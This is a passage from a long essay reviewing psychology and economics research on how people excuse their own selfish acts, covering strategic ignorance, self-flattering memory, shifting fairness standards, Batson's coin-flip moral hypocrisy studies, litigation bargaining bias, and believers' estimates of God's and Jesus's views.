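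In the newest work, Tho Pesch and colleagues had the same participants make several kinds of decision, dividing money between themselves and a charity and between two charities. In the ordinary case, with their own money at stake, 23% stayed ignorant. When they had to choose between an efficient and a fair division for two charities, 20% did, which was not significantly different. The share dropped to 13% when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other. Some people may dislike making trade-offs, including those between other people's interests.

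About 17% of the participants were generous when they were shown all the facts and selfish when they could avoid some of them, while 3% did the opposite. Roughly three quarters of the 17% had stayed ignorant, but more than half of those had also skipped information when none of their own money was at stake. Only about one participant in twenty fully matched the prediction of Smith's account by being generous when informed, selfish when uninformed, and ignorant only when their own money was at stake.

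Inattention cannot explain why anyone would pay to stay ignorant, yet 20% to 40% of participants in some studies said they would, according to the British Psychological Society's summary of the meta-analysis. Grossman and Hua add that people readily click to see the facts when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. So some people do avoid facts as Anna did, but they are probably a minority of those who fail to look.

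### Remembering oneself as more generous

Someone who already knows what she did can no longer choose not to find out, but she may be able to forget. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues tested this in five experiments in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020). They recruited 3,190 people and excluded about 950, mostly for failing comprehension checks or doubting the set-up, but the main results were the same with everyone included.

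Each participant divided a sum of money five times, each time with a different anonymous partner. They chose percentages because they didn't know how large the sum would be. In every experiment but the first, they also stated what division they considered fair. After they had done about five minutes of number problems, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given away on average. In the laboratory, anyone who answered within 10 percentage points received a bonus of 5 Swiss francs, and online the bonus shrank with every point of error.

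On average, people remembered giving more than they had. The error came from those who had given less than they themselves considered fair, who made up between a quarter and a third of the participants who chose freely. Their errors had a standardised size of 0.30 to 0.54, which psychologists would call small to medium. Everyone else's errors showed no bias in either direction, including those of people who gave little but thought that was fair. The bias therefore depended on whether people fell short of their own standard, rather than on stinginess as such.

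Many of those who fell short still remembered correctly. In the third experiment, 79 out of 143 made no error, and about two thirds of the other 64 erred in their own favour.

If people had forgotten what they gave and guessed that it was the amount they thought fair, those who gave more than that should have remembered giving less, but they didn't. Ordinary mistakes could also look self-serving, because someone who gave almost nothing can hardly remember giving less.

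In the last experiment, Carlson and colleagues had 579 new participants repeat the exact choices of earlier ones and told them they were not responsible for the amounts. Those who repeated ungenerous choices showed no significant bias, with an effect of 0.11, compared with 0.42 for people who had made the same choices freely. The choices themselves therefore probably did not cause the bias.

Experimenters forced some people to give less than they thought fair, and some of these people still remembered giving more than they had. When Carlson and colleagues separated them by how responsible they felt, the bias appeared only in those who felt at least partly responsible. One would expect this if people misremember to avoid blaming themselves. But the experimenters did not assign participants to feel responsible, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

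Participants may also have remembered correctly and lied. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely, since lying cost money, the choices were anonymous, and the experimenters could check the answers. But the sums were small, and some people might give up a few cents to look better.

The result appeared in three experiments in which people chose freely and had stated their own standard. Evidence from related studies is more mixed. Carlson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people remember their unethical acts less well, but also a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues that failed to replicate such an effect for imagined acts. Carlson's participants had actually kept the money, so that failure is not direct evidence against the finding. It is also unclear how far the finding extends to serious wrongs, which people may remember for years even if they want to forget them.

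### How far forgetting can improve a person's opinion of himself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled selective memory in the early 2000s. In their model, a person receives good or bad news about himself and may later forget the bad news. They ask what he should believe when he recalls no bad news.

Suppose Tom has dinner with old friends every month. Half the time he behaves well, and half the time he drinks too much and insults somebody. He remembers only one insult in five. Over 100 dinners, he behaves well at 50 and badly at 50, and he remembers 10 of the bad ones. That leaves 90 dinners about which he recalls nothing bad, and he behaved well at only 50 of them. If he knows how his memory works and recalls nothing bad about last month's dinner, he should be 50/90, or about 56%, confident that he behaved well.

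In general, let *q* be the probability of good news and λ the probability that he remembers bad news. Good news always leaves him with nothing bad to recall. Bad news does so with probability 1 − λ. By Bayes' rule, his confidence on recalling nothing bad should be

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − λ)).

With *q* = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, this is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If Tom is unaware that he forgets, he will treat λ as 1, and the formula gives a confidence of 1. He is then certain that he behaved well, whereas if he knew that he forgets, the same memories would make him only slightly more confident than having no memories.

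Forgetting does not raise the aware Tom's average opinion of himself. He has no confidence in his conduct at the 10 dinners he remembers as bad and 56% confidence at the other 90, which averages exactly 50%. He feels better about the insults he has forgotten but worse about the evenings when he behaved well, because he can no longer be sure of them. The less Tom knows about his own forgetting, the more it raises his average. If he knows he forgets some insults but thinks he remembers four in five, his confidence after a dinner with no bad memories is 83%, and his average is 75%. The unaware Tom's average is 90%.

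A person who knows how much he forgets can still benefit from forgetting. Suppose Tom will accept the next invitation as long as he thinks he probably behaved well at the last dinner. He accepts after 90 dinners, compared with 50 if his memory were perfect. Bénabou and Tirole were especially interested in such effects, because confidence can keep people working at something they would otherwise give up. But Tom can think better of himself on average than he deserves only if he underestimates how much he forgets.

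The same reasoning applies to chosen ignorance. If Anna remembers throwing away the receipt, and knows that she avoids reading things only when she is afraid of what she will find, she has learned a good deal about the money without reading it. To keep her good opinion of herself, she must also overlook why she didn't read it. The debaters made a similar mistake when they failed to take into account that they had collected arguments for their own side.

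Carlson's participants had some sense that their memories were unreliable. Those who made larger errors were less confident in their answers, and people who had fallen short of their own standard were less confident than people who had met it. But a person can doubt a memory without knowing which way it is wrong. Someone who thinks he gave 30%, and that he could be out by ten points in either direction, has no reason to lower his estimate. To correct it, he would need to know that his mistakes tend to favour him.

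## Changing the standard to fit the act

Anna cannot always hide the facts from her judge. Once she has to admit that the forty pounds belong to her friend, she can still look for a rule that lets her keep the money.

If she comes to believe that anyone may keep a small sum found in a friend's coat, and would not mind if a friend did it to her, her standard has changed. She may instead still believe that people should return what isn't theirs, but count the dinner he never paid for as a debt that cancels the forty pounds, in which case she has changed only how she applies the standard. Either way she keeps the money without feeling guilty, and an experiment that measures only how people rate themselves cannot distinguish the two.

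### The need for a justification

People cannot adopt just any rule that suits them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". If they can't find one, they often have to accept a conclusion they dislike.

In the 1970s, critics who doubted that wishes affect reasoning at all pointed out that a person who draws a flattering conclusion may only be reasoning from what he already believes. A student who has always had good marks, for example, has some grounds for expecting more of them. Kunda replied that a wish could work through ordinary reasoning. A student who wants to believe he will do well searches his memory for reasons to think so, and he remembers his successes more readily than his failures. Each memory may be accurate,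 but he doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, or that he could have justified the opposite conclusion.

The same can happen with rules, because people usually know several that apply. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment on fair pay that Messick and Sentis published in 1979. Participants imagined that one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours, and they said what the second person should get. Their answers averaged $35.24 if they imagined having worked the 10 hours themselves and $30.29 if they imagined having worked the 7 hours.

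Equal pay per hour would give the longer worker $35.71, and equal pay for everyone would give him $25. The people who imagined working longer came very close to the hourly figure. The others were almost exactly halfway between the two figures, as they would be if half of them had favoured each rule. A stranger could accept either rule as reasonable, so a participant could pick the one that suited him without feeling that he was cheating, though he would have had more trouble justifying $60.

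Bicchieri and Mercier discuss a similar case in *Self-serving biases and public justifications in trust games*. Many people feel that they should return a favour, but an earlier experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri found that this norm loses its appeal when the favour leaves the two sides unequal. The person who received it can then cite equality instead. Xiao and Bicchieri suggested that people prefer the convenient norm when they could publicly defend it as reasonable.

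Kunda's limit therefore leaves the most room for bias where reasonable rules conflict. It also depends on a person's own idea of what a dispassionate observer would accept. When Anna is alone with the money, that observer exists only in her imagination and she decides whether he is persuaded, so the limit restrains her only as far as her sense of what he would accept is still sound.

### Flipping a coin and ignoring the result

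Daniel Batson, an American psychologist, studied what he called moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In the first experiment of *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), he and his colleagues asked 20 people to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a raffle prize, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The stranger would never learn that anyone had made the choice.

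Sixteen of the 20 participants took the better task for themselves, but only one of them said afterwards that this was moral. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that those who took it rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on a nine-point scale, while those who gave it away rated theirs at 8.4. Most of those who took it had kept their standard and acted against it, which is a further reason to doubt that half of all wrongdoing needs self-deceit.

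The experimenters then told new participants that people generally thought it fairest to give both sides an equal chance, and gave each of them a coin to flip in private if they wished. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten assigned themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten flippers only about once in a hundred such experiments, so some of them must have ignored the result. Yet those who took the better task after flipping rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without flipping.

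The flippers who had won honestly might have raised the average rating. To check this, the experimenters labelled the two sides of the coin and secretly watched what people did. Those who lost the toss and took the better task anyway rated themselves at 5.56, still above the 3.89 of people who hadn't flipped the coin. Batson, Thompson and Chen concluded in *Moral hypocrisy* that the honest winners could not explain the higher ratings. But 5.56 is barely above the middle of the scale, so the coin seems to have made the cheats feel a little better about themselves without convincing them that they had behaved well.

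With an unlabelled coin, a man could toss it, see tails, and decide that tails had meant him. Labelling the coin removed that excuse, but people cheated about as much as before, which suggests that they had not misread the coin. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people might appear moral to themselves. They could see their behaviour as moral when it wasn't, or they could avoid comparing it with their standards. The evidence favoured the second. A person who avoids the comparison changes neither the facts nor the standard, much as Anna did when she bought lunch and thought about the afternoon.

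If the cheats were avoiding a comparison, making it harder to avoid should reduce the cheating. Psychologists often use a mirror for this because people who can see themselves become more aware of what they are doing. With a mirror on the wall, people who flipped the coin no longer took the better task more often than chance would predict. Among those who didn't flip it, 62% took the better task, compared with 90% in the earlier experiment.

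When the experimenters kept the mirror but did not state a rule of fairness beforehand, some of the cheating came back, and some participants gave an answer that Batson's team had not seen before. Out of about 15 people, four said that the most moral thing was to take the better task themselves, and five said there was no morally right way to assign the tasks. Batson and his colleagues thought these people had chosen a standard to suit what they had done, because the mirror made it hard to ignore a gap between their standard and their actions.

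Sie doubts that taking the better task is wrong. She imagines two people kneeling to pick up a stranger's spilled groceries. If both see a valuable bracelet at once, it would be awkward for one of them to grab it. But if one person arrives first and sees it alone, he has no duty to flip a coin for it with whoever comes next. Batson's participants happened to be the ones choosing, so they may have been more like the person who arrives first. They might have called their choice immoral only because the experimenters had raised the subject of fairness.

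On this view, the four people who approved of taking the better task may have thought about the question and answered it sensibly. Sie's argument weakens the claim that the mirror made people change their standard, but it does less to explain why someone would flip a coin and then ignore the result, since a person who thinks he is entitled to the better task has no need to flip one. He might have meant to abide by the result but changed his mind when he lost. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, an article from the same line of research, calls this "overpowered integrity" and reports evidence for both it and hypocrisy.

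Batson's groups were small, but larger studies have found the same cheating. In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) asked 1,151 people across three online studies to assign a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task. Participants could use a coin or another randomiser to decide. Of those who said they had used one, 68%, 88% and 69% took the shorter task. If half of them should have lost, and everyone who won took the shorter task, then about 37%, 76% and 39% of the losers cheated. The same calculation gives about 80% for Batson's experiment. Some of the online participants probably never used a randomiser. These studies support the finding about cheating, but they did not repeat the mirror experiment, so its result is still based on few people.

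Batson (2008) reports in *Moral masquerades* that imagining oneself in the other person's place appears to have limited effects. Smith might have hoped it would help, since his account of moral judgment begins there.

### Guessing what a neutral judge decided

Linda Babcock and her colleagues asked people to predict the decision of a real judge, whereas participants in Batson's experiments had at most consulted an imagined one. Babcock's experiments used a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver after an accident. Students played the two sides in pairs and read the same 27 pages of testimony and evidence. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and both sides paid legal fees for any delay. If they failed to agree, the motorcyclist would get whatever the judge had awarded after reading the same pages. The award was $30,560, but the students didn't know this.

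Before negotiating, each student guessed what the judge would award, with a reward for coming close, and also said what settlement would be fair. Everyone had the same facts and the judge had no stake in the result, so the guessing task was about as close as an experiment can come to asking people what Smith's spectator would think. Across a series of such experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were nearly twice as high as the defendants'.

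In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested when the bias arises by varying when students learned their roles. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the case, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

Students who already knew their side seem to have read the evidence differently. Both groups had the same interests by the time they negotiated, so if wanting more money directly changed a person's idea of fairness, learning the role late should have done nearly as much harm as learning it early. A plaintiff who knew his role while reading might linger over the driver's speed and pass quickly over the motorcyclist's mistake. He could then apply the same standard as the defendant and sincerely reach a higher figure. Kunda describes a similar result from experiments on accuracy, in which telling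 people they would have to justify their judgments reduced their bias only if they heard this before they saw the evidence.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Once again, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication a success. That overstates the result, because their own Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. People's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for all of the remaining effect. Any effect therefore probably comes from biased application of the standard, but its size is uncertain.

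In another experiment, in 1997, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 49 pairs of students negotiate a settlement, and asked some of them to list the weaknesses of their own case first. Among pairs who weren't asked to do this, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% failed to settle. Among those who listed their weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. Both groups had read the damaging evidence, but most students seem to have given it little thought until they were asked about it.

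Warning people about the bias did not work. When Babcock and colleagues told negotiators about it in earlier research, the negotiators expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves. Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to be enough either. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which people investigated a case of cheating at a university, on behalf of either the university or the student. The researchers told them to be objective, but their judgments still leaned towards the side they worked for.

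The investigators had only a side to defend, like the debaters whose beliefs shifted towards the side they had drawn. Stark and Milyavsky report that law students and practising lawyers also, on average, judge fairness in favour of the client they represent.

Outside the laboratory, Babcock and other colleagues studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides accepted that teachers should earn about as much as those in comparable districts, but the unions tended to name better-paying districts as comparable. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) cites this study as evidence that the bias also affects experienced negotiators. But union leaders could have named those districts as a tactic, without believing the comparison was fair. The case still shows that a shared standard may settle little when each side can decide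 what one of its terms covers.

### Asking the same people before and after they act

In *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences* (2014), Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval tested whether people's standards of fairness change after they act. Participants said which divisions of money they considered fair and unfair in three games. A week later they played the games for real money, then answered the same questions again.

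In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept it. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, one player sends money that the experimenters multiply, and the other decides how much to send back. The divider in the dictator game and the second player in the trust game can therefore keep everything without risk, but a divider in the ultimatum game who offers too little may get nothing.

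Rustichini and Villeval found that people often changed their view of what was fair after playing the games. The changes came mostly from those who had behaved selfishly and had more power. In the dictator game and the second part of the trust game, where selfishness was safe, people's actions differed most from what they had said they would do.

This is better evidence of a changing standard than the lawsuit provides, because the games are so simple that a player has hardly any facts to weigh. If he called an even split fair last week, kept most of the money today, and now says that keeping most of it is fair, he can't have changed his view by misreading testimony, as someone judging the lawsuit might.

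But he may not have held the old view very firmly. People can praise equal shares in a questionnaire without giving anything up, and some may have found out what they really thought only when they had money in front of them. If so, playing the game corrected a careless answer. Selfish players changed most, but that does not rule out this explanation, since their first answers would have been furthest from their real views.

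Rustichini and Villeval report that the weaker players tended to agree that the stronger side could fairly take more. They were not flattering themselves, since this view went against their own interest. Power may therefore change what both sides regard as fair, in addition to giving the powerful an excuse. In *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, Lois and Riedl studied power in modified ultimatum games. Players with more control over the decision, or with a better alternative if bargaining failed, gave themselves more and also thought it fairer to do so.

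### Observers as a yardstick

Comparing two interested parties shows that they disagree, but not which of them is biased. In the experiment on pay, people who had worked longer and those who had worked less differed by about $5. The first group may have asked for too much, the second may have offered too little, or both. To find out, researchers need the opinion of someone with no money at stake.

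The economist James Konow tested this idea in an experiment published in 2000. Pairs of participants earned money together by preparing letters for the post. The earnings were then divided either by one of the pair or by an outside observer, who received a fixed fee and so gained nothing by favouring either side. Observers generally gave people more for extra work they had chosen to do, but not for a higher rate of pay that the experimenters had arbitrarily assigned. Participants who divided the money between themselves and a partner kept more than the observers would have given them.

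The extra money measures how far people depart from an impartial division, but some of them may have known they were being greedy. To measure bias in their standard, researchers must also ask them what division is fair and compare their answers with the observers'. Suppose the observers say $10 out of $20 is fair, and a man takes $15. If he also calls $10 fair, he has acted against a standard he still accepts. If he calls $13 fair, he has probably moved his standard, or how he applies it, by $3 and knowingly taken another $2.

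In *Blind Spots*, Konow (2004) distinguishes the effect of having a stake from the effect of having information, because an observer may disagree with a participant for reasons other than bias. The person who folded the letters knows how tiring it was. If an observer doesn't know this and awards him less than he thinks he deserves, the difference comes from the observer's ignorance as much as from anyone's bias. Smith asked for a spectator who is informed as well as impartial, so the observer's award can serve as the standard only if both people know the same facts.

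The comparison has other limits. Observers can share a prejudice, as Smith's neighbours can, which the comparison will not reveal. It is also easier for them to be strict, because they don't have to live by their verdicts. And they often disagree, so experimenters usually compare averages, which can show that a group is biased but not which of its members are. If observers' answers range from $8 to $12, a man who says $12 may be bending the standard, or he may be one of the many people who would have said $12 anyway.

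### Thinking worse of the person one has wronged

Smith says that people revive old resentments. Anna could do this and still keep all her rules about money. She would only have to believe that her friend is the sort of person who deserves to lose forty pounds.

Rafael Di Tella, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Conveniently Upset* (2015). They modified the dictator game so that the recipient could also behave badly by accepting a side payment that reduced the total money for both players. The experimenters let some dividers take a large share of the recipient's tokens and others only a small share. The recipients did not know about this difference, so it could not affect their behavior.

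Dividers who were allowed to take more did so. They were also more likely to believe that their recipient had accepted the side payment, and they guessed that more recipients overall had behaved unfairly. Since the experimenters had assigned the limits at random, these dividers had no better reason than the others to think badly of the recipients. Di Tella and his colleagues concluded that people avoid being generous by distorting what they believe about others.

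If so, the dividers changed their report about the recipient but kept their standard. They could still believe that honest people deserve a fair share while doubting that this person was honest. But the dividers who took more may also have reasoned from their own behaviour. Someone who has just taken a stranger's money might expect other people to be greedy too, even without wanting to excuse the taking.

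Nadja Ging-Jehli, Florian Schneider and Roberto Weber used observers to test the idea again in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2020). In their game, a player could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from doing harm later, so a player who wanted the money had a motive to believe that his opponent was malicious. The experimenters paid players and neutral third parties for accurate guesses about what the opponents would do, and the two groups' guesses did not differ.

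That is a serious problem for the claim that people generally think the worst of anyone they stand to gain from, but less of a problem for Smith. Both experiments measured beliefs about a stranger, not anger, and the players had no past with each other. Smith was describing people who have old hatreds to revive, and Anna has months of small grievances to choose from when she wants to be annoyed with her friend. An experiment with anonymous strangers leaves out most of what his explanation relies on.

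### Judging oneself while remembering numbers

If people excuse themselves by finding justifications, they should do it less when they are too busy to look for any. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested this in 2008. Participants could divide a pleasant and an unpleasant task between themselves and someone else, either at random or as they liked. According to Jones (2011), the choice in one of the researchers' studies was between 10 minutes of easy work and 45 minutes of logic puzzles and tedious exercises. Other participants only watched someone else take the better task. Both groups then rated how fair the act was.

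In a 2008 study by two researchers at Northeastern University, people who had taken the better task for themselves rated their choice as fairer than did people who had watched someone else make the same choice. But when participants had to keep a string of digits in mind while judging, those who had taken the better task rated their choice just as unfair as the observers did.

The observers' judgments are again the standard of comparison, and they help with a problem in the design. People who thought it wrong to take the better task may have assigned the tasks at random, leaving mostly lenient people to judge themselves. This could explain why the two groups differed in the ordinary condition, but not why the difference disappeared when people had to remember digits, because the same selection had happened before they were given the digits.

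The result suggests that the standard had not changed. If these people had come to think it fair to take the better task, having to remember a few digits should not have restored their old view. They seem to have first reacted to their own act as they would to a stranger's, and then reasoned their way out of that reaction. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Working to Ignore Our Vice*, takes this as support for the possibility that the more people reflect on their past behaviour, the more they "make false angels" of themselves. The result also fits Vernon Smith's view that feelings acquired without reflection can serve people well.

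This finding doesn't fit well with Adam Smith's view that people are partial about their own acts afterward mainly because they fail to examine them. In the experiment, people who had time to examine what they had done had a better opinion of themselves.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, in which 150 Chinese students rated how acceptable various wrongs were. In some stories the student had done wrong, and in others someone else had. Students who had memorised an easy string, such as seven identical digits, were 0.495 of a point more lenient towards themselves than towards others. Among those who had memorised difficult strings, the gap was only 0.03.

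Students in a third group first did a tiring exercise, naming the colour of words while ignoring their meaning. Their gap was 1.005 points, twice that of the control group. Sun and colleagues explain this by ego depletion, the theory that people use up a limited supply of self-control. But when 23 laboratories tried together in 2016 to reproduce a standard ego-depletion result, they found almost no effect.

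The difficult strings also had a surprisingly large effect. The students said the strings interfered only slightly with reading, rating them 2.9 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.1 for the easy strings. It would be odd if so mild a distraction removed nearly all of people's partiality for themselves. The wrongs were imaginary, too, so nobody had a real act to excuse.

A failed replication is another reason for caution about this line of work. In an earlier study, Valdesolo and DeSteno found that people also excuse wrongs by members of their own group. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated that study in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, with 610 participants in groups formed for the experiment and 606 in political groups. They did not reproduce the original findings, though they saw some favouritism of other kinds. They did not test the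 effect of remembering digits.

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues put students in a bad mood before they judged. The difficult strings then made them more lenient towards themselves instead of less. If this holds up, people's first reactions to their own conduct are fair only when they are reasonably calm, and having less time to think would not help the man with the furious letter judge it any better.

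## Do people make an ideal judge agree with them? Evidence from beliefs about God and Jesus

Many religious people believe in a judge who knows everything they have done and has nothing to gain from the verdict. This judge resembles Smith's impartial and well-informed spectator, except that believers think the judge is real. Steven Byrnes counts Jesus among the figures whose imagined approval people may find rewarding, so it matters whether believers can make the judge they imagine agree with them.

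Believers could make God agree with them more easily than the students in Babcock's lawsuit experiments could make the judge agree with them, because the judge's real award could prove the students wrong. A believer who wants to know God's opinion of marijuana can pray, read scripture or ask a priest, but different denominations do all this and reach different answers. People have long suspected that believers model God on themselves. *The faces of God in America* quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who wrote in the sixth century BC that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses.

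### What people think God thinks

The psychologist Nicholas Epley and four colleagues tested the suspicion in seven studies, published as *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009). They first surveyed Boston rail commuters, university students and a nationally representative sample of Americans. Yong (2009) explains in *Creating God in one's own image* that participants gave their own views on issues such as abortion and the Iraq War, then estimated the views of God, the average American, and celebrities such as Bill Gates. Their own views matched their estimates for God more closely than their estimates for other people.

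The match between people's own views and those they attribute to God could easily have an innocent explanation. *The Ultimate Argument from Authority* (2009), a blog post about the research, points out that people may have learned their morals from their religion, or that their culture may have shaped both their own beliefs and their idea of God's. A Catholic who opposes abortion because her church does will report that God agrees with her without projecting her view onto him. People don't get their morals from the average American, so one would expect a looser match between their own views and those they attribute to him. Epley asked people for their own views first, which keeps their answers about God from influencing their answers about themselves but doesn't rule out the influence of years of religious teaching.

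In two further studies, researchers tried to get round the problem by changing people's own opinions and checking whether the opinions they attributed to God changed too. In one, about 145 people read arguments about affirmative action. Some read a strong argument for it (it counters bias in the workplace) and a weak one against it (it raises uncomfortable issues). Others read a strong argument against it and a weak one for it (Britney and Paris agreed with it). The first group supported affirmative action more than the second, and were also more likely to think that God supported it.

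In the other study, 59 people each wrote a speech about the death penalty that either matched or opposed their own view, then delivered it to a video camera. The researchers measured their beliefs before and after, according to the University of Chicago's announcement. People's own views shifted towards the position they argued for, and so did their estimates of God's view. Across the two studies, estimates of other people's beliefs did not shift as consistently.

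These results show that people inferred God's opinion partly from their own, which the surveys alone could not establish. Reverence cannot explain the results, because neither religious teaching nor the culture changed during the session.

The whole result could still arise, however, without anybody wanting God's approval. Someone who believes that God is never wrong, and who has just become convinced that affirmative action is fair, has to conclude that God thinks so too. She has no such reason to think that Bill Gates agrees with her. Epley himself attributes much of the effect to a lack of information. People can't ask God directly what he believes, or ask others who know his views, so they rely on their own beliefs.

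The same reasoning applies to Smith's spectator. A man who sincerely thinks his furious letter is fair must also think that a fair observer would approve of it. Honest people and self-deceived people will therefore both report that the ideal judge agrees with them. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make people want a particular answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, the experimenter could randomly choose half the participants to gain money from some policy, then ask everyone what God thinks of it. If the people who stood to gain were more confident of God's support, wishful thinking would be the likely cause. Epley's participants read arguments and gave speeches, but they had no stake of this kind.

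In the last study, 17 people lay in a brain scanner and judged a list of social issues from their own point of view, God's, and the average American's. The researchers focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, which is more active when people think about their own minds than about other people's. It was about as active for God as for the self, and less active for the average American. This makes it somewhat more plausible that people answer questions about God by consulting themselves rather than by recalling doctrine. But a brain region can be active for several reasons, and the scans do not show whether anyone wanted God to agree with them. With only 17 people, the study could also have missed a difference between God and the self.

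Epley and his colleagues contrast beliefs about God with a compass, which points north whichever way its owner faces. They suggest that these beliefs may point people further in the direction they already face. They allow that God's presumed views might still guide someone who is unsure of her own. Nearly all their participants were American Christians, though Epley suspects that people of other faiths reason similarly.

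### Where liberals and conservatives put Jesus

Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, asked American Christians in an online survey to rate their own political views from 1 (extreme liberal) to 100 (extreme conservative), and then to rate the views Jesus would hold if he were alive today. The averages below are for 213 liberals and 261 conservatives.

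| | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 21 | 77 | 56 |
| Jesus's views | 27 | 73 | 46 |

Two groups with the same Gospels described a Jesus almost as divided as they were.

Neither group claimed that Jesus would agree with them completely. Both conservatives and liberals admitted that he would be more liberal than they were about taxing the rich to help the poor and letting illegal immigrants become citizens, and more conservative than they were about abortion and gay marriage. Ross and colleagues had expected this, because Christians idealise Jesus and know that they fall short of him.

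People can admit a disagreement more easily if the subject doesn't matter much. About half of the liberals and two thirds of the conservatives said that Jesus's teachings on personal morality and on caring for the less fortunate were equally important. Among the rest, liberals chose caring by more than four to one, while conservatives chose morality by three to two. Some Christians could therefore admit that Jesus disagreed with them on one issue and still believe that he cared more about the issues on which they agreed. Similarly, people in the experiment on fair pay favoured whichever reasonable rule suited them.

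Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show whether people's politics or their image of Jesus came first. A woman may be a liberal because she grew up in a church that preached about the poor. They also suspect that much of the adjusting is collective, since church leaders stress some teachings and pass over others. If so, a person can inherit an image of Jesus that suits her politics without having distorted it herself.

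On the four issues, Catholics placed Jesus an average of 23.6 points from themselves, compared with 19.4 points for Protestants. Official church teaching may make it harder for Catholics to assume that Jesus shares their opinions, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

### A judge who disagrees

People sometimes imagine God as stricter than themselves. *My mind, your mind, and God's mind* (Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues, 2018) asked children and adults whether various acts were acceptable, and whether God and a person named Pat would think so. Children aged 5 to 8 gave much the same answers for themselves, God and Pat. Adults thought God was less likely than they or Pat were to accept controversial acts, such as telling a small lie to make someone feel better. However, the study that included these acts had only 56 adults, and 63% of them were not religious. The nonreligious adults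 may have been describing the God other people believe in, which doesn't require admitting any fault.

Believers also imagine God as fairer than themselves. In *God Values the Lives of My Out-Group More Than I Do* (Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues, 2020), people heard about a man of their own religion who comes upon a burning house. He can save the five children inside, but he would die doing it. Among 128 Christians in Fiji, 64% of answers favoured saving Christian children and 47% favoured saving Muslim children. When the same people said what God would want, the figures were 84% and 90%, with no bias towards Christian children.

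In a study by Pasek and colleagues, 384 religious Jews in Israel thought God would share most of their bias. They favoured saving Jewish children in 55% of answers and Palestinian Muslim children in 24%, and they thought God would favour saving Jewish children in 54% and Palestinian Muslim children in 29%. The study followed up *Thinking from God's perspective decreases biased valuation*, an experiment in which 555 young Muslim Palestinians also thought God was less biased than they were. In a related series of seven studies, *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups*, Julia Smith, Pasek and colleagues asked people to rate how human other groups were, both for themselves and as they thought God would.

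In these cases the imagined judge seems to correct partiality, as Adam Smith hoped the man within would. But no participant had to enter a real burning house, and crediting God with noble opinions requires no sacrifice when no one has to act on them. Pasek's participants also answered for themselves just before answering for God, which may have prompted them to look for a difference.

An imagined judge can be stricter than a person and still become more lenient as he does. Suppose a manager rates the wrongness of padding an expense claim at 50 out of 100 and thinks God would rate it at 70. After two years of padding his claims, he rates it at 20 and thinks God would rate it at 40. He can still feel humble because he thinks God is 20 points stricter than he is, even though the rating he now attributes to God is lower than his own original rating.

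The gap between a person's views and the judge's is therefore a poor measure of the judge's independence. A better measure is how much the judge's views change when the person's do. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, the views the two groups attributed to Jesus differed by about 8 points for every 10 points between the groups' own views. But the survey compared different people, who may never have changed their minds. Epley's speech experiment followed the same people through a change of opinion, and the views they attributed to God changed too, at least within one session.

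### Verdicts on one's own wrongdoing

Most of this research is about public questions. A man's opinion of the death penalty rarely affects what he thinks of himself, so he has little to gain by imagining that God shares it. Smith was concerned with a judge of a person's own conduct, and people should be much more tempted to imagine that such a judge agrees with them. Some newer studies come closer to Smith's case.

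York University's *Why do we see karma in everyday life* (2025) describes research led by the psychologist Cindel White in the United States, India and Singapore. People tended to see their own good experiences as karmic rewards and other people's misfortunes as deserved punishments. Participants in India and Singapore were somewhat less inclined to flatter themselves, but the pattern appeared in all three countries. People were judging themselves favourably, but they were explaining things that had happened to them, and White notes that they could take credit without it being clear what they had done to earn it.

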